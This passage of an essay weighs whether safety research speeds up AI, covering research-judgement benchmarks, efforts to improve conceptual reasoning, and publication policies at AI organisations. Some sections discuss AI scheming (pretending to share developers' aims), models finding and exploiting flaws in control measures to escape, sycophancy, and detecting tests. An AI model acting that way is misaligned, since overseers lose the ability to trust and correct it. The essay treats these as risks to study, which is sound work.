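Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The tasks have quicker, more reliable scores than most research does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half.

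This trend is a useful warning of how soon AI could speed up its own development. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, but governments and companies would want to know about it.

The same work could also help developers improve the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, which prevents models from learning the answers, but they describe the design and the models' weaknesses. For example, one model, unlike the strongest human researchers, rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement wasn't due to chance. They also think companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill, so a public score could encourage them to start.

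One of their experiments may have produced a capability gain. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient at 53% higher cost. That efficiency gain equals about 1.4 months of progress on the trend. The 95% interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have helped. If it did, the gain was in one skill on this benchmark, and it would bring transformative AI forward by much less than 1.4 months.

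TasteVal's overall capability side effect is probably small for now. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, so a frontier lab that wanted to train for research judgement could easily make its own. The effect would be larger if the benchmark became a public contest between companies. The biosecurity test in *Safetywashing* has less of this problem because developers score higher when their models know less about weapons. TasteVal can't reverse its scores in the same way, since companies want models that are good at research.

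### How well have the predictions held up?

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that training on users' preferences would make models more capable, because people prefer smarter models. ChatGPT's success and the 79% correlation for MT-Bench both fit that warning. But the prediction was fairly easy by then, since OpenAI had already published the InstructGPT results. Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that truthfulness tests mostly reward accuracy also held up, but whether their advice about calibration holds depends on the measure used.

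Fears that interpretability research would advance AI capabilities have only partly come true. The research has contributed to some new architectures, but there is no clear case in which it brought transformative AI forward by months. The more serious prediction, that these side effects will grow once interpretability starts to work well, has not been settled.

Better forecasting tools may not help much. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The models closed only about half the gap between guessing that each score would match the previous one and making the best possible prediction. Predicting what other people will do with a discovery years later is much harder.

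Experts don't fully agree even about the safety benefits of research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Their estimated agreement was 77%, even though they had discussed their disagreements and the benchmark used only judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

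A good record can't rule out harm, because a few projects probably cause most of it. Suppose someone traced 100 interpretability projects and found that none had led to a lasting capability advance. After *n* projects without an advance, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, so up to 3% of projects might still produce one. If each advance brought transformative AI forward by a month, the average project could be bringing it forward by up to 22 hours.

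On the earlier assumptions, a year of one researcher's safety work does as much harm as good if it brings transformative AI 53 minutes closer. If each project takes one researcher a year, someone would have to trace about 2,500 projects without finding an advance before the record alone could rule out net harm, and nobody has a record that long. The 22-hour figure is an upper limit on the average, which may be close to zero.

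## Can the skills that safety research needs be improved on their own?

Most of the projects discussed so far speed AI up by accident. In 2026, some safety researchers are making AI more capable on purpose, but only at the kind of reasoning that safety research needs. They hope AI can then do much of that research before it becomes too dangerous to control. Critics doubt that anyone can improve this kind of reasoning without speeding up AI in general.

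The skill in question is conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that experiments and proofs can't readily settle. Philosophers rely on it, as do people debating whether a future AI would deceive its developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, argues in *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* that alignment requires especially strong conceptual reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld leads a team at Redwood that is trying to improve it.

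### Why AI may automate safety research late

Cooper and colleagues expect that once AI can reduce AI risk as well as human experts can, its output might far exceed what people produce unaided. So it matters a lot whether this happens before AI acquires dangerous abilities. There is reason to worry that the dangerous abilities will come first, because companies train models mostly on tasks with plentiful data and reliable feedback, and models are usually worse at everything else. A program can check whether code runs or whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't check an argument about what a superintelligence would want.

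Cooper says that so much safety work is hard to check because much of it concerns AI more capable than any human, for which there are no past cases to use as a comparison, and because people may have to get some things right the first time.

Other safety work is easy to check, and AI is already good at some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one AI chip and used the test scores to improve it. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers had at most eight hours each, which is not long to develop a training method. But giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't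 improve their results, so the agents seem not to have needed much guidance.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. Until that second step works, conceptual research can delay everything else.

Suppose conceptual work takes up 30% of the time in a safety project, and AI does the other 70% ten times as fast. The project then takes 30% + 7% = 37% as long as before, so it is only 2.7 times as fast. A capabilities project with 5% conceptual work would be 6.9 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of conceptual work, the safety project would be 4.5 times as fast as it was without AI, and the capabilities project 8.3 times. Doubling the speed of conceptual work therefore speeds up the safety project by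 a further 68% and the capabilities project by a further 21%.

A gap of a few months could matter a great deal. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast six months before it does the same for safety research, capabilities research does five years of work at the old rate in the time safety research does six months. Closing the gap a month sooner would give safety research nine extra months' worth of work. If, as assumed earlier, a month of acceleration does as much harm as losing ten months of safety research, this would offset bringing transformative AI 27 days closer.

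### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Researchers need to measure conceptual reasoning before they can improve it. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues at Redwood and Anthropic introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks. Random guessing scores 0 on each.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items in the index | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
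| LMCA | Rate arguments as experts rated them | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 consistency tests | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

LMCA tests models on judging arguments because nobody can verify which conclusions are right. Each argument is a critique of one of 560 short texts that take a position on a subject such as philosophy or AI risk. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments using a detailed rubric, and other researchers independently rated some of the same ones. For about 50 arguments, four to six people each gave a rating, then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total.

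People agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but not perfectly. A model with ideal judgement would therefore score only about 85, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

A high LMCA score partly means agreeing with Cooper. The other ratings make it less likely that the benchmark just rewards one person's quirks, but colleagues with a similar outlook can make the same mistake. ACCoRD avoids this problem by testing logical consistency. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to *A* and *B* together than to *A* alone. A model can pass such tests and still be consistently wrong, so the two benchmarks complement each other.

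As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start to level off near their ceiling in about a year.

This trend weakens the case for selective improvement, because companies seem to be improving conceptual reasoning anyway, and outsiders may only make it arrive somewhat earlier. However, the index measures how well models judge other people's arguments, and a model could match Cooper's ratings without being able to do Cooper's research. LMCA can also test whether models invent good arguments, by having a second model rate them, but those results don't yet count towards the index.

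### Working on what companies neglect

Oesterheld thinks his work does little to speed up AI because companies are already trying so hard to improve general skills, including AI research. A few outsiders add almost nothing to that effort, but they can do a lot to improve a skill that hardly anyone is working on.

Suppose 10,000 people work on general capabilities and 20 on conceptual reasoning, and ten more join the 20. If progress is proportional to the number of people, conceptual reasoning now improves 50% faster. If a tenth of the newcomers' work also improves general capabilities, it adds the equivalent of one person to the 10,000. Over a year, that brings transformative AI less than an hour closer.

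He also weighs side effects against opportunity costs, the good that researchers give up when they choose a different project. On the earlier assumptions, a year of one person's safety work moves safety research forward by almost nine hours, and a project that is 20% better than average adds another hour and three-quarters. Since a minute of acceleration cancels ten minutes of safety research, the better project still beats an average one with no side effects if it brings transformative AI less than about ten minutes closer. A full-time capabilities researcher brings it only about five minutes closer in a year.

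Rejecting a clearly better project because of ordinary side effects therefore loses a lot. But a researcher can easily overrate a favourite project by 20%, especially since experienced people often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better.

Companies may not neglect conceptual reasoning for long either. Carlsmith expects market pressure to improve it, since ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking. He is less hopeful about philosophy and futurism, where people have a worse record of judging each other's work. If he is right, outsiders can help most on questions where it is hardest to tell whether a model has improved.

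Oesterheld's argument also implies that outsiders could do serious harm by improving a dangerous skill that companies neglect. He accepts this, and considers it much more worrying than a small boost to AI research. His example is the skill of finding flaws in the measures developers use to control untrustworthy models. Safety researchers would like AI to find these flaws so that developers can fix them, but a model trying to escape could use the same skill.

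### Can a skill be easy to improve without speeding up AI?

A critic of selective improvement argued in 2026 that its supporters hold three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that it is easy to make models better at conceptual reasoning, that conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills needed for AI research, and that outsiders can't do much for AI research because companies have already found the easy improvements. The critic asked why, if the skills overlap, an easy improvement in conceptual reasoning wouldn't also be an easy improvement in AI research skills.

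Oesterheld replied with an example about Ainu, a language of northern Japan with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could probably make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, but would have no special ability to make them better at debating ethics in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

The reply works because a skill can have several parts. Suppose success at conceptual reasoning depends on *G* + *N*, where *G* is general reasoning and *N* is whatever else philosophy requires. Success at AI research depends on *G* + *M*, where *M* includes engineering knowledge. The skills overlap because both include *G*. If companies have already worked hard on *G* but ignored *N*, an outsider can easily raise *N* without affecting AI research. The three beliefs are consistent as long as the easy gains are in *N*.

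The Ainu example can't show that these skills can be improved on their own. A language consists mostly of words and grammar that are useless for anything else, while good judgement about messy arguments might be mostly *G*. The critic suspects that it is, because models seem to be bad at AI research and alignment research for similar reasons. They have poor judgement about what to believe and are unreliable when there is no known right answer.

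Oesterheld has some informal evidence on the other side. When he tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 on decision theory, they sometimes justified a choice with statements like "because 0>1". He didn't remember them making such mistakes in other mathematics. The models could apparently compare numbers but failed to do so in an unfamiliar setting, and a few examples might fix that without making them better at mathematics.

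This is only a recollection about old models. Fable 5's near-perfect DTBench score also suggests that such gaps can close quickly. If ordinary training closed this one, outsiders had little to gain by working on it.

The safety research skills that are easiest to improve without also advancing capabilities may be the hardest to measure. Conceptual reasoning is easiest to separate from AI research when it concerns values, since a model could predict the result of every experiment and still have poor views on what AI should be aligned to. But in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and may depend on something specific to humans rather than on an objective truth. Predicting how a new training method will change a model's behaviour is easier to check, but it is also much closer to what capabilities researchers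 do.

### Do skills and techniques spread?

The critic's main example of unwanted spread to other skills is chain-of-thought prompting, which seemed harmless but turned out to help with many kinds of problems. The critic also cites research in which training on logic problems improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests. A method for making models better at philosophy might also improve their other skills.

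Capabilities researchers have told Oesterheld that training on one type of task usually doesn't generalise very far at smaller scales. He considers longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions exceptions. When he proposes a philosophy dataset, the researchers often say it is too different from what customers use models for to help much. Their lack of enthusiasm is mildly reassuring, because they have a strong interest in finding data that would speed up AI research.

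The two sides also disagree about which skills AI research needs. The critic thinks that inventing better architectures, or models that keep learning after training, mostly requires thinking about questions that have no known answers to check against. One commenter replied that a model as good as a human philosopher would be unlikely to invent something like the attention mechanism, because progress depends more on narrow technical skills.

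Oesterheld adds that a company that wanted more creative AI researchers would do better to train models on mathematics and AI research than on philosophy. If a program can check the answers, a model can attempt a mathematics problem a billion times and training can reward the one brilliant solution. Nobody could find the best of a billion philosophy essays, so training would mostly reward noise or essays that fooled the grader. The recent rapid gains on TasteVal, the benchmark of research judgement, fit this view, although they don't show which kind of training caused them.

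Oesterheld agrees with the critic that techniques spread by default. If someone finds a new way to train models on questions without clear answers, companies can use it to train research judgement too. He therefore prefers to provide materials, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions, test questions, and instructions for models that grade philosophical work. These take a lot of effort to make but teach companies little that they could use elsewhere. He thinks working on general techniques is a poor use of his time anyway, because companies will look for them without his help.

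This reply is good if researchers can keep to it, but projects change. A team that collects philosophical arguments may discover a better way to train models on them. The critic wants such teams to decide in advance what they will do with dangerous findings.

### Is trust harder to get than skill?

People can hand conceptual research over to an AI only if the AI is good at it and trustworthy. The critic thinks trust is the bigger problem. Skill will probably come with more capable models, but sycophancy and similar faults remain unsolved, and worse ones may follow. The critic would rather researchers worked on those faults directly, or on stopping models from noticing when they are being tested.

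Oesterheld replies that current models are aligned enough that making them more capable would make them more useful for alignment research. Claude Opus 5.5 helps with experiments much more than Opus 4.1 did, and he expects the same for conceptual work. He also points out that the alternatives have side effects, since experiments on alignment training teach companies about how training works.

Experiments are a favourable example because people can check the results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, objective tests showed whether an agent's method worked, so nobody had to trust the agent's opinion. A conceptual argument may have no such test. If a sycophantic model argues persuasively for what its user already believes, greater skill could make any mistake harder to spot. The honesty method would be especially useful here if it made models point out weaknesses in their own arguments.

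A model that is better at judging arguments could also help. It might find the flaw in another model's argument, so people could rely less on the model that wrote it. Improving this skill selectively would therefore have some value even while people have little trust in the models, as long as the two models don't share the same bias.

The critic also worries about work that takes time no matter how good the AI is. People trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from access to models six months early, whereas AI companies would gain a lot. Another commenter answered that better AI safety researchers would get more done in the time that remains. Both points are right, so the balance depends on how much one expects from legislation and from technical research.

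### Could better reasoning help AI to scheme?

A model schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Redwood's researchers called the risk that better conceptual reasoning would make scheming more likely "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". They still expected such reasoning to help safety more than it helps scheming.

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues the opposite. On this view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. A model that has never worked out what its aims imply has no long-term plan to hide. Fixing the weakness would bring coherent, misaligned agents sooner, and people would get less help from safer models on narrower tasks before then.

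This objection conflicts with the critic's. The critic thinks people can't improve AI's conceptual reasoning without improving AI in general, but williawa thinks conceptual reasoning is almost independent of overall capabilities. If the critic is right, general progress will remove the protection anyway, and selective improvement will only remove it slightly sooner. If williawa is right, selective improvement will hardly speed up AI research but could make scheming much more likely.

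The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggest that any such protection is already shrinking, but they don't show how much there was. A model might need only simple reasoning to see that deception would serve its aims, in which case making it better at philosophy would add little danger.

### Two plans for using better reasoning

Supporters of selective improvement differ on what job they want AI to do. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want to prepare for handing safety research over to AI. They think the AI would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They also think the handover would be safer with a less capable model, so they suggest improving the skills that alignment research needs while advancing general capabilities as little as possible.

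Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, wants AI to become better at strategy so that it can help arrange a pause in AI development. He recognises that this would work only if the AI were aligned, and that greater strategic skill could make things worse.

Greenblatt and Stastny's plan requires AI to do a huge amount of research that people can't fully check. Dai's plan requires much less work from AI, because a few good arguments might be enough, but powerful people would have to accept them. Acceleration also harms Dai's plan more, because governments may need the remaining months to negotiate a pause, however good their advice is, while an AI researcher can do a lot of research in that time.

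The critic thinks Dai's approach would favour AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power and would probably use them to argue against a pause. Oesterheld would instead train AI to judge whether a pause is justified, which should help whichever side is right. He would gladly include substantive arguments for a pause in the training data, but is more wary of material that persuades through psychology. His approach makes the skill less useful for propaganda, though companies could still ignore an assessment they didn't like.

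### An experiment on transfer

The critic would be more optimistic if someone showed that a narrow skill could improve without a more general mechanism behind the improvement. The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides weak evidence for this. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, so the skill doesn't follow general capability exactly. But the companies' models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what would happen if someone trained a model on philosophy.

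An experiment could compare four copies of a current model, each with the same amount of extra training:

| Copy | Extra training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary text | Provides a baseline |
| B | Arguments rated by experts | Tests whether the skill spreads |
| C | AI research tasks, using the usual method | Shows what direct training achieves |
| D | AI research tasks, using a method developed for philosophy | Tests whether the technique spreads |

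Researchers would then test each copy on new conceptual questions and on AI research. Different people should rate the conceptual answers this time, since copy B may have learned only the original raters' tastes. If copy B scored one point higher than copy A on AI research and copy C scored 20 points higher, then training the conceptual skill would have improved AI research ability 5% as much as training it directly.

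Oesterheld would expect a small figure and the critic a larger one, but even 100% might be acceptable. On the earlier assumptions, one researcher's safety work does net harm only if it speeds up AI more than ten times as much as full-time capabilities work, which puts the limit at 1,000%. Training on philosophy is very unlikely to help AI research ten times as much as training on AI research itself. But the limit falls to 100% if a month of acceleration does as much harm as losing 100 months of safety research, instead of ten.

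The comparison between copies C and D matters more, because a company can use a better technique everywhere. If a technique made the whole field 0.1% faster for a year, it would bring transformative AI almost nine hours closer. That is ten times what one researcher's safety work can make up for in a year.

The same copies could help test the claim about scheming. *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, a blog post by someone whose wish to improve AI reasoning has met strong objections, proposes measuring desirable skills against undesirable ones such as strategic deception. If copy B became much better at judging arguments but no more likely to deceive than copy A, that would count against williawa's prediction. But a model good enough at scheming might hide it, so a rise in deception would be more informative than no change.

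Small side effects would be hard to detect. The margin of error in the TasteVal experiment on longer thinking was so wide that Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed about 90 times as much data to tell a 5% improvement from none. At the recent rate of progress on that benchmark, a 5% improvement takes about six days. If philosophy training sped up all of AI research by that much, it would have to move safety research forward by about two months to make up for it, and an experiment of ordinary size could miss the effect.

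## How much does it matter how widely results are shared?

A discovery speeds up only the people who know about it, so a finding that does little harm inside one team may do a lot once it's published. Suppose a field has 100,000 equally productive researchers, and a new training technique makes anyone who uses it 1% more productive. If a safety team of 20 keeps the technique to itself, the technique adds at most a fifth of one person's work, which over a year brings transformative AI about a minute closer. If the team publishes it and everyone adopts it, it adds the work of 1,000 people and brings transformative AI almost four days closer.

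The difference would be much smaller if the 20 people worked for the company with the most capable models. That company's progress largely determines when transformative AI arrives, so a technique that the whole company uses in secret could hasten its arrival almost as much as one that everybody uses.

### From one team to open weights

There are several steps between telling nobody and telling everyone. The table applies them to the honesty method.

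| Who gets what | How it can speed up AI | What safety gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| One team has the method | Team members may leak it or take it to a new job | The team can build on it, but nobody else can use or check it |
| One company has it | The company can build it into its products | That company's models become more honest |
| Trusted outside researchers have it | More people could leak it | Outsiders can find mistakes and extend the work |
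| People can apply for access | Reviewers may let in someone who passes it to a competitor | More safety teams can use it, but reviewers may turn away critics |
| The public hears that it works, but not how | Competitors know it is worth looking for, and investors take an interest | Customers and governments can demand honest models, but nobody can check the claim |
| The public gets a full paper | Any competent company can rebuild it and improve on it | Every developer can use it, and anyone can criticise it |
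| The public also gets the code and the model's weights | Less skilled groups can use it at once | Outsiders can repeat the experiments exactly, but users can train the honesty away |

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run and change the model, but competitors still have to work out much of how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data.

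Even the early steps carry some risk. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, then *n* people all keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses this to show that 30 people who are each 99% reliable have a 74% chance of keeping the company's secrets. The chance falls to 21% if each is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. A frontier lab may need to tell far more people. If 1,000 people know a secret and each is 99.9% reliable, the chance is 37%. The formula treats all leaks as equally bad, though a vague remark at a conference does less damage than a stolen file.

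A reader of the essay by Soares and Bensinger pointed out that announcing a result without the method also helps competitors, especially if they know where the researchers had been looking. Conjecture treats even its interest in a published technique for faster training as hazardous information, because news of that interest could draw others' attention to the technique.

### The case for keeping results private

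Soares and Bensinger consider publishing capabilities research an even more obvious mistake than doing it. Researchers who are unwilling to stop the work can at least stop publishing it, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Soares and Bensinger accept that private results leak over time and so still bring AGI closer, but potentially by a lot less than published ones.

One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey put this in game theory terms: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." People cooperate when they give something up for the good of the group, and defect when they gain by making the group worse off. A researcher who publishes an impressive capabilities result gets the credit and the job offers, while everyone shares the risk. The comparison works less well for safety research, since publishing a good safety method benefits the group too.

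The respondent who had advised keeping any capabilities work private warned that teams that promise to stop publishing when it matters usually publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" first, often because they think they need papers to hire good people. By the time they stop, a competitor can guess the rest. This is a good argument for setting a publication policy early, before anyone knows which results will be important.

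It is hard to tell in advance which results those will be. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) illustrates this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if alignment theory is like that, researchers should share it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If alignment theory is more like probability theory, publishing it could lead to new capabilities five or ten years later.

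MIRI recognised that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because a theory then has little time to influence capabilities. In 2018 it was too unsure about the timing to rely on that reasoning. The argument for publishing theory is stronger in 2026, at least for people who think transformative AI is only a few years away.

### The case for sharing them

A safety method protects people only from the models built with it. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build transformative AI first, and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. One company discovers a method that halves this chance for any company that uses it. The total risk falls from 20% to 18% if the company keeps the method secret, and to 10% if all five use it. The company should therefore share the method unless doing so would bring transformative AI forward enough to add more than eight percentage points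 of risk.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. A company may believe that the honesty method works when the method has only taught the model to lie more convincingly. Researchers elsewhere might notice, but only if they can study the method or the model. When MIRI stopped publishing, it expected to lose useful criticism from visitors and other scientists, and to have more trouble recruiting researchers and raising money.

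Keeping a result secret may also give one company a dangerous lead. A careful company could spend the extra months on safety, but a reckless or power-hungry one could use them to gain control over everyone else, so the value of the lead depends on whether people can trust the company that has it. But publishing helps competitors catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety.

One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey thought that limiting disclosure can often reduce the harm of capabilities work, and sometimes eliminate it. The respondent also thought that such limits can easily fail and can reduce the benefit to alignment. Often the best choice is to publish only part of a project. For example, a team can publish its tests for dishonesty and the evidence that current models fail them, and withhold a trick that made training cheaper. This works only if other people can use the tests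 without the trick.

### Does the research on misuse apply to acceleration?

People have studied the same choice for research that criminals or hostile governments might misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publication helps defenders more than attackers. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on those two things and on whether publication leads more people to look for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads.

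Computer security often favours publication, because attackers may already know about a flaw in a program, and its developer can send every user a correction within days of learning about it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their belief in openness from this field without checking that the same conditions hold. For example, nobody can send out a correction that stops people from believing fake videos.

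The pair ask what norm the whole field should follow, so they don't let a researcher argue that someone else in the field will publish anyway. The field can change what its other members do. In the RLHF example, the three safety teams together could delay a method far longer than any one of them could alone. A researcher can still argue that attackers will discover a result independently, because attackers don't follow the field's norms.

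Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to harm that nobody intends, which makes it easier to apply to acceleration. AI companies take the place of attackers, and safety researchers the place of defenders. Some of the factors then make publication look worse:

- Criminals often can't turn a paper into a weapon, but a frontier lab can test a new training method within weeks.
- No correction gives back lost time. The nearest thing to a solution is faster safety research, and on the earlier assumptions it has to gain ten months for every month of acceleration.
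- Developers adopt a safety method most readily when it makes their products better, which is also when it is most likely to speed up AI. A costly method for controlling untrustworthy models would do less harm in print, but fewer companies would use it.

The chance that others will discover a result independently makes publication look better. Thousands of skilled people at AI companies are looking for the same improvements, so they are more likely than criminals to find a given method on their own.

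The biggest difference between preventing misuse and preventing acceleration is who must not get the result. Researchers who want to prevent misuse have to keep it from malicious people, but can usually share it safely with an established company. If they want to prevent acceleration, they have to keep it from the most capable companies, which are often the ones that pass a security check most easily. A programme that gives trusted developers early access may therefore work well against misuse and do nothing about acceleration.

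Code and weights also matter less for acceleration than for misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the insight, the code and the trained model separately, because each helps different people. Code is most useful to people who can run it but couldn't write it. That describes many criminals, but frontier labs can write the code themselves and need only the idea. This fits EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 did most of the damage before anyone copied the model. A model strong enough to do AI research is an exception, since anyone who downloads it gets more research labour as well as an idea.

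### What organisations have done

In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stayed inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI said part of the reason was that its researchers had been holding back from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. It expected the policy to speed up its work overall, despite the loss of outside help. In 2020, MIRI reported that the research had made limited progress and began to move away from it. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with this, since alignment theory is difficult, but it did mean that few outsiders could help.

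Conjecture adopted more detailed rules in 2022, classifying each project as secret, private or public. It kept a list of everyone who knew about each secret project. It could share private projects with named groups, such as another safety organisation, and public ones with anybody. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Requiring outside approval helps protect against researchers sharing work because they want credit for it, and against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic judge decides for everyone.

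Conjecture relied mainly on reputation to enforce agreements with other organisations, since alignment was a small field and people would remember who had leaked. It would dismiss any employee who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. Reputation is a weaker protection now that the field is larger and companies pay a lot for people who know their competitors' methods.

In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it was careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but at first used it for safety research, and released Claude only when the best public models had nearly caught up.

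Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company blocked some papers entirely.

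These rules may have slowed Google's competitors, but commercial secrecy is a poor substitute for a safety policy. Sherwood News reports in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that DeepMind also held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A policy meant to limit acceleration would usually let researchers publish findings like these, because they help people judge a model without showing how to build a better one.

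Most of the leading American models in 2026 are closed. A table published by Epoch AI in May lists that year's main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as available only through the companies' own services. Meta's Muse Spark is also closed, although Meta earlier published the weights of its Llama models. But Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and Amazon released those of its large model Ergo on 1 December.

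Anthropic still withholds information that could help competitors, including the evidence it redacted from METR's October report. But it no longer holds its models back until others have caught up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on 3 December. Competitors learn what is possible from every such release, even if Anthropic publishes nothing about how it trained the model.

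### How long does a secret last?

The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a company can stay ahead. For each open model, Raschka found when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of capabilities. The best open model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three.

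Open models are further behind in some skills. In October, Barry reported a gap of six to seven months in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs.

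General indexes may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, and may do so unintentionally if its questions appear in the training data.

These figures don't directly measure how long a secret lasts. A particular secret can last longer than the gap if an open developer reaches the same score with a different method and never learns the original one, or if, as Raschka points out, the closed lab had its method for months before it released a model that used it. But another frontier lab may discover the method long before any open developer does. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored within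 half a point of each other, and the companies released all three within eight weeks.

Reasoning models are the clearest example. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind the closed frontier. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, and keeping the method secret seems to have delayed competitors by only about four months. Chain-of-thought prompting was known only to a small circle for a few years although nobody was keeping it secret, which suggests that a finding can go unnoticed for much longer than a company can protect one that everybody wants.

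Keeping a method secret for a few months usually delays transformative AI by much less than that. If a method makes all capabilities research 2% faster, keeping it secret for three months delays transformative AI by 1.8 days. The delay would be longer if the method sped up research more, or if transformative AI were so close that it might arrive before anyone else found the method.

But a delay of a few months now leaves followers further behind than it used to. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons, which meant closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, the same delay means tasks 2.3 times as long. Secrecy may therefore have less effect on when transformative AI arrives than on who is ahead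 when it does.

Secrecy at the frontier labs can be a reason for other people to publish. Suppose a university group finds a version of the honesty method that makes capabilities research 2% faster and safety research 10% faster, and the leading lab would find it three months later. Publishing now would bring transformative AI 1.8 days closer. If each day of acceleration does as much harm as losing ten days of safety research, that is equivalent to losing 18 days. If the lab would publish the method when it found it, other safety researchers would gain only three months' use of it, worth nine days of safety research, so the group should not publish. But if the lab would keep it secret, and other safety researchers would otherwise wait a year for it, they would gain 37 days and the group should publish.

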